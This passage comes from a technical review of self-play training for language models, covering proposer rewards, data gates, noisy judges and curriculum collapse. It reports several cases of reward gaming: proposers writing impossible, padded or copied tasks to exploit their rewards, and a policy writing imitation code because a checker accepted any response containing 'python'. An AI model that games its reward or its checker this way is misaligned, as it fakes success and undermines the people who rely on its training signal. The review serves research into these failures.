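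The moderate task earns the same 0.245, so the reward itself doesn't favor misjudged tasks. But good tasks stop earning reward once the policy masters them, and their replacements have to be harder while still being within reach. Misjudged tasks don't have to be within reach, since even an impossible task can have a pass rate of 0.5, so they may become relatively easier to find as training goes on.

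This example shows an incentive, not a measured result. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) offers some support for it, reporting that rewarding medium difficulty alone often leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. To prevent this, it gives no reward for tasks that fail a validity check.

The difficulty reward 1 − q pushes the proposer in the opposite direction. False acceptances now lower its reward, so the leniently judged task earns 0.57, against 0.95 for the one judged correctly. The tasks that earn the most are impossible ones, or ones on which the judge rejects good work. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time but the judge accepts only a tenth of those successes, q is 0.08 and the reward is 0.92, even though the policy has nearly mastered the task.

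Setting the proposer's reward to zero when no attempt passes removes impossible tasks only if the judge never accepts a failed attempt. If the judge accepts 5% of failures (f = 0.05), an impossible task has a 34% chance of at least one acceptance in eight attempts. Exactly one acceptance gives an estimated pass rate q of 1/8 and a reward of 0.875, the highest possible.

More attempts would not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues prove that their reward ranks tasks correctly by distance from the target pass rate as the number of attempts grows. For two tasks whose distances differ by 0.3, their bound on the chance of a wrong ranking falls below 5% only at about 220 attempts each. The proof also assumes that the judge marks attempts correctly. If it doesn't, extra attempts improve the estimate of q but provide no information about p.

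### Collapse with a perfect checker

The strongest evidence that the proposer is the weak part comes from formal mathematics, where the checker makes essentially no mistakes. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean 4, a language where a program checks every step of a proof. Because the program accepts only valid proofs, q equals p apart from sampling error.

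The experiment started with 3,323 target theorems, mostly translated by machine from existing maths problems. In each round, the proposer, called the Conjecturer, wrote one easier, related theorem for each target still unsolved. The policy attempted each theorem eight times. The proposer received no reward if the policy never proved the theorem or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, its reward was 1 minus the policy's pass rate.

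This reward eventually produced needlessly complicated theorems. After about four million generated attempts, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. A statement of this form is true if any one of its parts is true, so extra parts can make it look harder without requiring a new idea. The policy received more solvable practice problems, but they did not help it solve more targets.

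Bailey and colleagues propose Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which adds a third model called the Guide. It starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the proposer and policy, and it stays frozen. The Guide reads each new theorem alongside its target and gives three ratings: relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and 1 if the theorem has redundant premises or 0 if it has none. The score is

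relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 reduces the whole score to zero. A useful theorem rated 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundant premises, scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If its conclusion were a chain of unrelated alternatives, it would score nothing.

The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the difficulty reward. If the policy proves the useful theorem in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 before rescaling. The convoluted version earns zero at the same pass rate. With the Guide in place, the conclusions stayed close to the targets in length and form.

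The experiments that removed one part of SGS at a time give a more mixed picture of the Guide's importance:

| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Best throughout; projected to level off at 67.1% solved |
| No Guide | Projected to level off at 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer, no Guide | Worse than both, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Proposer not shown the unsolved targets, no Guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

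The Guide raised the projected ceiling by only 1.6 points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. Showing the proposer an unsolved target had a larger effect. The version without a Guide still did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the collapse wasted practice and slowed progress but didn't make the policy worse.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter policy had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved in four attempts at each. It had also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The comparison with the larger model favours SGS, which had used millions of attempts and trained on the same theorems throughout, so the second result is more convincing evidence that better practice tasks can keep training going.

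The policy can also cause the proposer to fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained the policy with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group, the policy's attempts soon became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and neither outcome earned the proposer any reward. The proposer stopped learning, and the final result was about the same as with no proposer. A weak curriculum may therefore result from a policy that has stopped exploring.

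### Different wording, same skill

Tasks can look varied and still be repetitive. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits has the same solution as one about vehicles and wheels, but a program that compares wording will treat them as different. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in R-Zero, which penalises questions for sharing words with others in the same batch.

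The share of new questions that GPT-4o classified as equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even as the falling penalty suggested that questions were becoming more varied. The proposer could avoid the penalty by rewording a question or returning to one from a previous round. For Qwen3-4B, average maths accuracy rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

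Li and colleagues changed how the system measures repetition. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, using general variables in place of names such as "apples". A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar solution methods have similar lists. The proposer loses reward when a question is similar to others in the batch and to those stored from all earlier rounds.

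With these changes, accuracy kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6%. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered final accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of solution methods lowered it by 2.1. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, so a curriculum can evidently remain useful even when more than half its questions are repeats.

Repetition may not be the only reason for R-Zero's decline. R-Zero and R-Diverse both train the policy on its own most common answers, some of which are wrong, and these errors can build up over several rounds. R-Diverse kept improving with the same kind of labels, which suggests that more varied questions help. But it also mixed older questions back into training, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower without them.

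### Freezing the proposer

If training the proposer causes these problems, one remedy is not to train it. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They measured the policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always chooses the same one. Entropy fell both with and without proposer training, but it stayed higher without it.

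This evidence against the proposer is weaker than it looks, because one model plays both roles in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, so training the proposer also changes the policy. Chae and colleagues suggest that the two sets of updates put twice as much pressure on the same weights. That could reduce entropy even if the tasks were excellent. Higher entropy also shows only that the policy is still varying its attempts, which it can do without solving more problems.

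In SGS, which uses separate models for the two roles, freezing the proposer was harmful. The policy soon learned to solve the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote, so it had less and less useful practice. Freezing prevents the proposer from learning to exploit its reward, but also from adapting as the policy improves.

When Chae and colleagues changed the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward to peak at a 50% pass rate, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that the success of systems such as R-Zero, which use a similar reward, probably comes from other parts of their design.

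### Rewards that use more than the pass rate

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure directly whether a task would teach something useful. For each task with a verified solution, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on that solution would move the policy's parameters. It does the same for a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Two tasks with the same pass rate can therefore earn different rewards.

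On coding problems, with 32 maths problems as the reference, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on maths tests. But calculating gradients takes a lot of compute, and at 69 hours of GPU time, close to the total for the difficulty run, the leads were only 1.0 and 0.7 points. A single run that gave the proposer no reward scored 1.9 points lower on coding than the difficulty reward, and slightly higher on maths.

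The new reward also led to a degenerate task. In a Lean experiment, the reference for each new theorem was the proof of an existing theorem that the proposer could see. Copying that theorem gave an almost perfect match, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many of them differing only in variable names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the share of near-copies to below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the corrected version had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, in a single run of each.

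Another option is to reward properties of the task itself. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains models on mathematical optimisation problems. Its proposer earns reward only for problems that a standard solver can solve, and more if their structure is likely to be informative. This reward worked better than one based on the pass rate. The approach depends on researchers knowing what makes an optimisation problem instructive, and nobody knows this as clearly for office software tasks.

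*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with impossible tasks by making the proposer carry out each task before setting it. The proposer explores an environment, declares a goal, reaches it and saves the resulting state. The system then scores the policy by comparing its final state with the saved one, without using a model as judge. The proposer's reward combines a pass-rate term, 1 − |2p − 1|, which peaks when the pass rate p is 0.5, with bonuses for using varied actions and for each distinct subtask.

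On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps that agents operate through code, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% after training on human-written tasks. The demonstration proves the saved state is reachable, but the written instruction may still describe it badly. If an instruction allows several good outcomes and the proposer saved only one, the system will mark the others as failures. The bonus for subtasks could also encourage padding, which Liu and colleagues try to limit by removing duplicates.

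### Collapse to easy tasks

The opposite failure is a curriculum that becomes too easy. The usual rewards should discourage this, because a task that the policy always solves earns nothing under either 1 − q or q(1 − q), but it can still happen. A fixed proposer's tasks become easier relative to the policy as the policy improves, which happened in the frozen version of SGS. A model that receives no reward for difficulty may default to short, ordinary requests. Judging errors can also hide the problem. If the policy always succeeds but the judge rejects half of its successes, then q = 0.5 and a trivial task earns the maximum reward under q(1 − q).

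No one seems to have published a measurement of a web or computer-use proposer collapsing to easy tasks during training. The nearest figures describe a fixed set of tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) tested 217 tasks from Agent World Model, a generated collection, and classed 90% as easy in one measurement and 78% in another. A task counted as easy if agents averaged at least 0.8 on its checker over eight attempts. These figures show that generated tasks can be too easy from the start, but they do not measure how difficulty changes during training.

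Proposed tasks reportedly become harder during training. In SEAgent, Sun and colleagues give the example of a proposer for a drawing program that moves from "add a rectangle" to a red rectangle with 50% transparency. In *Tool-R0* (2026), a generator of tool-use tasks began with one-sentence requests that required a single tool call. Its difficulty score rose from 0.1 to 0.4 between the first two rounds and then levelled off.

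*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that over successive rounds, instructions grew longer, agents took more steps to complete them, and tasks came to involve several objects and combinations of skills. But greater length is ambiguous evidence of progress, since it was also the main symptom of collapse in the Lean experiments. To distinguish progress from collapse, researchers would have to test whether practice on the longer tasks improves performance on tasks from another source.

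### Earlier forms of the problem

Designers of learning systems met this problem long before language models. Zong and colleagues trace the idea of an adaptive counterpart to Daniel Hillis's work in 1990, in which sorting procedures evolved alongside test cases selected for defeating them. In 2017, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had one agent set goals for another in navigation and control tasks, a method called asymmetric self-play. A task-setter that earns reward only when the learner fails does best with impossible tasks. Later work on generated game levels therefore used regret, which measures how far the learner falls behind a stronger reference agent. An impossible level produces no regret because both agents fail. Needless complexity also appeared in theorem proving before SGS. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that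 one system, STP, needed filters to remove artificially complicated theorems, and that another, Minimo, produced longer theorems instead of deeper ones. Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a model can prove may grow exponentially, but they note that these could all be minor variations on the same ideas.

### Two tasks with the same pass rate

Even a better proposer reward can't distinguish between two tasks with the same q if it depends only on q. In the worked example, the moderate task judged correctly and the hard task judged leniently both have q = 0.43, so they earn the same reward, even though every accepted run on the first is a real success, compared with 12% on the second. Giving the proposer access to correct answers isn't enough to make it safe either, since *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that this speeds up collapse when the policy's own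 reward comes only from self-consistency.

The Guide partly solves this problem because it uses information that q does not contain. It reads the task and compares it with a goal that the designers care about, so it can give different scores to tasks with identical pass rates. That is enough to reject a convoluted theorem, but it is less clear that it would reject a desktop task that the judge scores wrongly. "Export the report to the Invoices folder" is short, natural and relevant, and a Guide with the SGS criteria would presumably score it highly. The problem is what the judge can see after the attempt, which those criteria do not cover.

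The Guide is also a model, and the proposer learns to raise its scores, so it could have blind spots too. In SGS, the Guide's scores stayed high throughout training, and separate counts showed that the theorems remained short and simple. But length and complexity were the faults that Bailey and colleagues had told the Guide to penalise, after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and revised its instructions by hand. Counts of length and complexity would not reveal other faults that nobody had noticed.

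Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training it to favour practice problems that soon lead to a solution of the target. This would come closer to answering the objection, because failures that pass for successes on a practice task should not help the policy solve a related target. But it would work only if the system could check the target reliably, as Lean can. On a desktop, the same lenient judge might grade both the practice task and the target.

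## The view that admission decides: strict checks before a task enters training

A program can sometimes distinguish a hard task from a faulty one before the policy attempts it, which a pass rate can't do. In *Survive or Collapse* (May 2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues argue that this kind of check, which they call a data gate, matters more for stability than how the system rewards the proposer or the policy. Training with a strict gate stayed stable even when the policy's reward came only from agreement among its own answers, but no reward they tried prevented collapse on Python tasks without one.

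### A gate on self-written programs

The proposer writes a short Python function and an input, an interpreter runs the function on that input, and the policy must predict the output without running any code. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acts as both proposer and policy under different prompts.

The gate admits a task to the training pool only if its program runs without an error and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, any response that the system can parse as a task enters the pool. The pool starts with 32 tasks and can hold 16,384, and the policy trains on a mixture of recent and older ones.

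Pu and colleagues combined the gate with two rewards for the policy. The grounded reward gives an answer 1 if it matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. For the self-consistency reward, the policy answers each question 16 times, and an answer that appears k times scores k/16, whether or not it is right.

The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 minus the policy's pass rate, which the system estimates from eight further attempts. It compares those attempts with the interpreter's output for a grounded proposer, and with the output the proposer claimed its program would give for an ungrounded one.

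Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, to rule out quirks of Python as the cause. An expression such as MAX(x, MUL(y, y)) has exactly one whole-number value for any given x and y. The gate admits an expression only if it has a value for every x and y from −2 to 2, which excludes division by y.

The table shows accuracy after training in the seven configurations. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

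| Gate | Proposer | Policy's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

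On Python, every run with the gate succeeded and every run without it failed. The ungated runs also collapsed on tests of two skills they were not being trained on, writing code and working out a program's input from its output.

The results for the artificial language are less clear. The test has 150 expressions, so the weakest gated run (0.60) and the best ungated one (0.58) differ by only about three expressions. The two ungated runs with a self-consistency reward clearly failed, ending far below their starting point.

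### Two routes to collapse

A self-consistency reward favours whichever answer is most common. Suppose six of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other six all differ. The rewards are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.0625, which GRPO converts into advantages of +1.09, +0.17 and −1.21. Training therefore reinforces the wrong answer much more strongly than the right one. Once all 16 attempts agree on the wrong answer, the advantages are all zero and nothing corrects the mistake.

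Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the policy's reward and its true accuracy. In both ungated self-consistency runs on Python, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the policy's answers nearly always matched each other and were almost never right. The gate helps by removing tasks without a definite answer. Any answer the attempts agree on is wrong if the program crashes, whereas on a valid program they may agree on the correct answer.

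Under a grounded reward, ambiguous programs cause the trouble. Python can list the words in a set in a different order each time it runs, so a program that turns such a set into a list has no single correct output. The proposer gets a higher reward when the policy fails, and the policy can't reliably predict an arbitrary order. Without an admission check, the pool filled with these programs, and comparing the policy's answers with the interpreter's output stopped being informative.

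In the artificial language, which has no ambiguous programs, the grounded runs stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate. Pu and colleagues conclude that the language made a gate unnecessary by ruling out such programs. The contrast with Python supports their explanation, but an uninformative reward should leave a policy roughly where it began, whereas accuracy on Python fell from 0.14 to almost nothing. One possible reason is that the proposer and the policy share a network, so training the proposer on bad tasks could also damage the policy.

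### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

Pu and colleagues compared two training runs on Python with the gate off and the policy's reward based on self-consistency. The run with a grounded proposer, which had access to correct answers, reached full agreement on wrong answers in fewer steps than the run with an ungrounded one. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since it seems natural to expect a grounded proposer to be safer.

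In their account, access to the interpreter's output leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs. These programs can be read in fewer ways, so the policy's attempts are more alike from the start. The self-consistency reward then reinforces the most common answer, and the attempts reach full agreement sooner. The true outputs affect only the proposer's reward, so they never correct the policy.

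The difficulty reward may add to the problem, because a grounded proposer earns the maximum reward when all the attempts agree on a wrong answer. The proposer could then favor tasks on which the policy is most consistently wrong.

The evidence for the paradox is limited to the speed of collapse on Python, where both runs ended near zero. On the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. A grounded proposer did no visible harm when the gate was on.

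### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues then weakened the gate so that it still admitted every valid program but also admitted each invalid one with probability ε. They tested seven values of ε from 0 to 1, always with an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency reward.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between training reward and truth rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

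At a 40% leak, the average score across several kinds of test was 0.329, compared with 0.619 under a strict gate. This was still slightly above the 0.313 recorded before training, so a researcher who checked only for a decline would have missed the collapse. The average fell below its starting value only at a leak of 70%.

In another run, the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but was 0.420 against the strict run's 0.674 at step 450, and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that a gate should stay strict even after training stabilizes. Oddly, though, a 5% leak did far more harm when it began late than when it was present throughout. Either the timing matters or results vary a lot between runs.

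### The shortage of new tasks

A strict gate did not keep the model improving indefinitely. In the fully grounded run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems until about step 440, after which it stagnated. Late in the strict self-consistency run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool.

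Loosening the gate did not relieve the shortage of admitted tasks. The share of proposals that entered the pool stayed flat up to a leak of 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues therefore attribute the shortage to a lack of tasks at the right difficulty for the policy. They suggest a better curriculum or occasional tasks from outside, which fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that showing their proposer unsolved theorems helped.

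Passing a validity check also doesn't mean a task is worth practising. A program that prints the same word every time would pass, and so would needlessly complicated code.

### Noisy rewards on a fixed set of tasks

Studies with fixed tasks suggest that training can survive a lot of error. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse GRPO with a judge that makes random mistakes. The result depends on s − f, the gap between the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts, which statisticians call Youden's index, J. A perfect judge has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. For a single task with true pass rate p, the model gives

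dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's marks. When p is between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the policy improves or deteriorates. Above zero, errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge.

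Rad and colleagues confirmed that the direction changes at J = 0 by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in its rewards. But extra steps cost money, and in practice training stops at some point. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy in those experiments scored between 14.6 and 16.0 at J = 0.3, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much performance drops at different verifier error rates. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems and inverted the test results for all attempts at randomly chosen problems. *Survive or Collapse* cites this work as finding that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The revised version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* no longer claims a general threshold. It reports average losses of less than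 one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, and of about two points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting the rewards of a whole group is a fairly mild error. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is (1 − ε)A − εA = (1 − 2ε)A, so a 20% error rate preserves 60% of the signal. Errors that affect attempts individually scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, they reduced the best validation score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group errors reduced it only to 0.891.

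Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no stable flaw to exploit. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's validation score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's marks kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the validation score finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with real tests.

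Persistent flaws can do much more damage than random ones, even without a proposer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic and planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors only slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy collapsed. A similar fault involving the word "Certainly" only stopped progress early, because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic correctly. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would occur.

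### Why a live loop may tolerate less

Pu and colleagues apply Youden's index, J, to their gate, which admits every valid task and a share ε of invalid ones, so J = 1 − ε. Accuracy collapsed when the gate admitted 40% of invalid tasks, even though J was still 0.6. They conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero, the threshold for fixed tasks.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, J describes verdicts on attempts, but here it describes decisions about tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. An invalid program has no correct output, so p = 0 and the equation predicts no improvement however good the judge is. The self-consistency reward also makes errors. Under a simple majority vote, a task whose most common answer is wrong has s = 0 and f above 0, so J is negative for that task even if the gate is perfect. The collapse at a 40% leak therefore doesn't show that the threshold for judging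 errors has moved.

There are still good reasons to expect less tolerance in a live loop, the main one being that the proposer can change how many bad tasks reach the gate. If a share v of its proposals is valid, the share of invalid tasks among those admitted is

ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v))

If a gate admits every valid task and 20% of invalid ones, invalid tasks make up 2% of admissions when 90% of proposals are valid, 17% when half are, and 64% when only 10% are. Training can push an ungrounded proposer toward more invalid proposals, because it earns reward whenever the policy's answers differ from its claimed output, even if the program would crash.

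Bad tasks also last longer than bad verdicts. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a problem whose results were inverted once would probably receive correct results the next time. An invalid program stays in the pool, where the policy may practise on it repeatedly. A direct test of tolerance for judge errors would use the same faulty judge in a live loop and on a fixed set of valid tasks, then compare the error rates at which training fails.

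### Self-consistency on valid problems

An older result challenges the claim that a strict gate is sufficient. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing maths problems and rewarded answers that matched the majority of 32 attempts. The problems had definite answers, so an ambiguity check would have removed little, and no proposer could change the problems.

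At first, the policy improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mostly competition-level problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. It ended up producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which maximizes a reward that depends only on agreement.

A similar experiment described by Gupta and Joshi helps explain the early gains. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so they correctly earn no reward. This protection disappears as the attempts converge.

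He, Zuo and colleagues explain the convergence in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). In their idealised model, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If that constant were 1.5, a majority answer that appears in 40% of attempts would appear in about 84% after five rounds, whether it was right or wrong. When they varied the settings of five self-generated rewards, nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Even runs with the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

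Encouraging the policy to vary its answers only partly helps. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority.

The gated self-consistency runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have remained stable because they were too short. The longest run that Pu and colleagues report lasted 700 steps, with eight tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, so it trained the policy on about 90,000 attempts. The decline on DAPO began only after at least 200,000 attempts. Pu and colleagues also used a penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the original model, which would delay collapse.

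Easier tasks are another possible explanation. Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse considerably by training only on the easiest third of DAPO, and a model's own short programs may be easy in the same sense. They also prevented collapse without changing the set of tasks, by taking the majority answers from the original model once and never updating them. The results were comparable to the peak of the version that kept updating its answers.

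The Python results therefore show that removing bad tasks can prevent a rapid collapse, but not that it makes a self-consistency reward safe in the long run. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) discusses the finding about gates and notes that there is still no unified account of why these loops degrade.

### What a strict gate requires

All seven configurations used the same 4-billion-parameter model and tasks with short answers. A larger model might start with more reliable majority answers, or it might find ambiguities that two runs of a program fail to expose. A program that gives one of two outputs with equal probability on each run passes the repeat test half the time.

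The gate also requires something to execute. Otherwise, a model has to judge whether a task is valid, and any invalid tasks it accepts can enter the training pool. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) weights each verdict on a task or an answer by the model's confidence. This limits the effect of uncertain verdicts, but a confident mistake would still carry nearly full weight.

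Partial checks are possible in richer environments. For the simulated phone-style apps in Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues keep a task only if the proposer has submitted a written instruction, the task has no redundant subtasks, and every app or object in the instruction appeared while the proposer was carrying out the task. These rules catch invented objects but not ambiguous instructions. Tasks on a live screen may be even harder to check, because the same actions can produce different results.

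## The view that the judge must keep learning

When no program can check a task or its result, the training loop depends on a model's judgement. Some researchers argue that this judge must train alongside the proposer and the policy, because a fixed judge that is good enough in the first round may no longer be good enough by the fifth.

### How training outgrows a fixed judge

A judge's error rate can rise without any change in the judge. Suppose it accepts 10% of failures on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. If hard tasks account for 20% of the policy's failures, the overall rate f is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the proposer then generates more hard tasks and their share of failures grows to 80%, f rises to 0.42.

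*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly majority-vote labels can deteriorate. It samples ten answers to each maths question and keeps the question for training only if three to seven of the answers match the most common one. Huang, Yu and colleagues expected this filter to remove badly posed questions too, because answers to such questions tend to scatter. Models of every size later declined. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, declined soonest and peaked after one round.

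Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 R-Zero questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol check whether they were valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed the filter, it was 27.6%. A question with missing or contradictory conditions has no correct answer, so at most 28% of the labels for those questions could have been right. The filter made the problem worse because it keeps questions that split the policy's answers, as invalid ones often do. The figures imply that a valid question was only about 60% as likely to pass as an invalid one.

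To test whether the invalid questions hurt training, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then repeated the training with those 507 repaired. The model's average maths score was 46.2% before training, 46.5% after training on the original set and 49.9% with the repaired set, so the invalid questions cancelled nearly all the benefit.

R-Zero uses the current policy's majority vote as its judge, so the judge changed in every round. The decline shows that tasks can become too hard for a judge, but also that updating the judge may not prevent this.

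### Mistakes that change during training

Even on a fixed set of tasks, a policy's mistakes change as it learns. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in four simulated environments: online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and multi-step search (DeepSearch). At early, middle and late stages of training, they collected failed attempts at the same held-out tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and they plotted the diagnoses so that similar ones lay close together.

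In WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures from each period formed fairly compact groups whose centres moved a long way during training. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the groups were looser and overlapped more, but they still moved. This kind of plot distorts distances, so it shows that the failures changed but not by how much.

Li and colleagues' system, ECHO, trains the policy together with a critic, a model that reads a finished attempt and its score and writes advice. The policy then tries again with the advice. If the score was s₀ before the advice and s₁ after it, the critic's reward is

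r = ln[(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The critic therefore has an incentive to find the small faults that remain in nearly correct attempts.

The advice became more specific as training went on. In WebShop, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late in training, while critiques that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. Freezing the critic lowered the final score in all four environments:

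| Environment | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

In SciWorld, the policy scored more than ten points lower with a frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the policy followed the critic's outdated advice too closely.

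These results are only indirect evidence about judges, because the critic gave advice and did not decide whether attempts succeeded. Each environment's fixed evaluator supplied the scores, including those used to reward the critic. The critic could therefore learn from an independent standard throughout, which a judge in an open-ended loop often cannot do.

### Agentic Self-Learning, phase by phase

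Agentic Self-Learning retrains the judge. Sun and colleagues use one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as task proposer, judge and policy, and give it a Wikipedia search tool. In a preliminary experiment, they compared three sources of reward for the policy: a program that looked for the reference answer in the policy's text, a fixed model as judge, and a judge that shared the policy's weights and so changed with it. The shared judge produced the best policy. Each round of the full system has three phases.

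In the first phase, the proposer writes questions with reference answers. The judge marks each reference answer several times, and the system keeps the question only if the average mark is above a threshold. The policy then attempts the question several times, and the judge marks each attempt. The proposer's reward is the entropy of the marks on the policy's attempts. The system saves every attempt with its mark.

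In the second phase, the judge marks the saved attempts again and earns a reward whenever a new mark matches the reference mark. Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about where the reference marks come from. They describe saving the judge's own marks from the first phase, but they also say that "rule-based verification" grounds the training.

If the references are the judge's own marks, this phase makes the judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the judge accepts a particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Accepting it will match the saved mark 70% of the time, and rejecting it only 30%, so training pushes the judge toward always accepting it. The same process removes occasional errors on answers that the judge usually marks correctly.

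In the third phase, the policy trains on the questions, with the judge's marks as its reward. If the average mark on a question is above 0.5, the system flags it as too easy, and the proposer must write a harder version in the next round. From the third round on, it does so by adding a reasoning step. If the average is lower, the proposer writes an easier version.

The judge's accuracy rose in every round on a separate test, in which it had to tell correct answers from wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. The shared weights may explain part of the improvement, since a model that gets better at finding answers should also get better at checking them.

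### What happened without judge training

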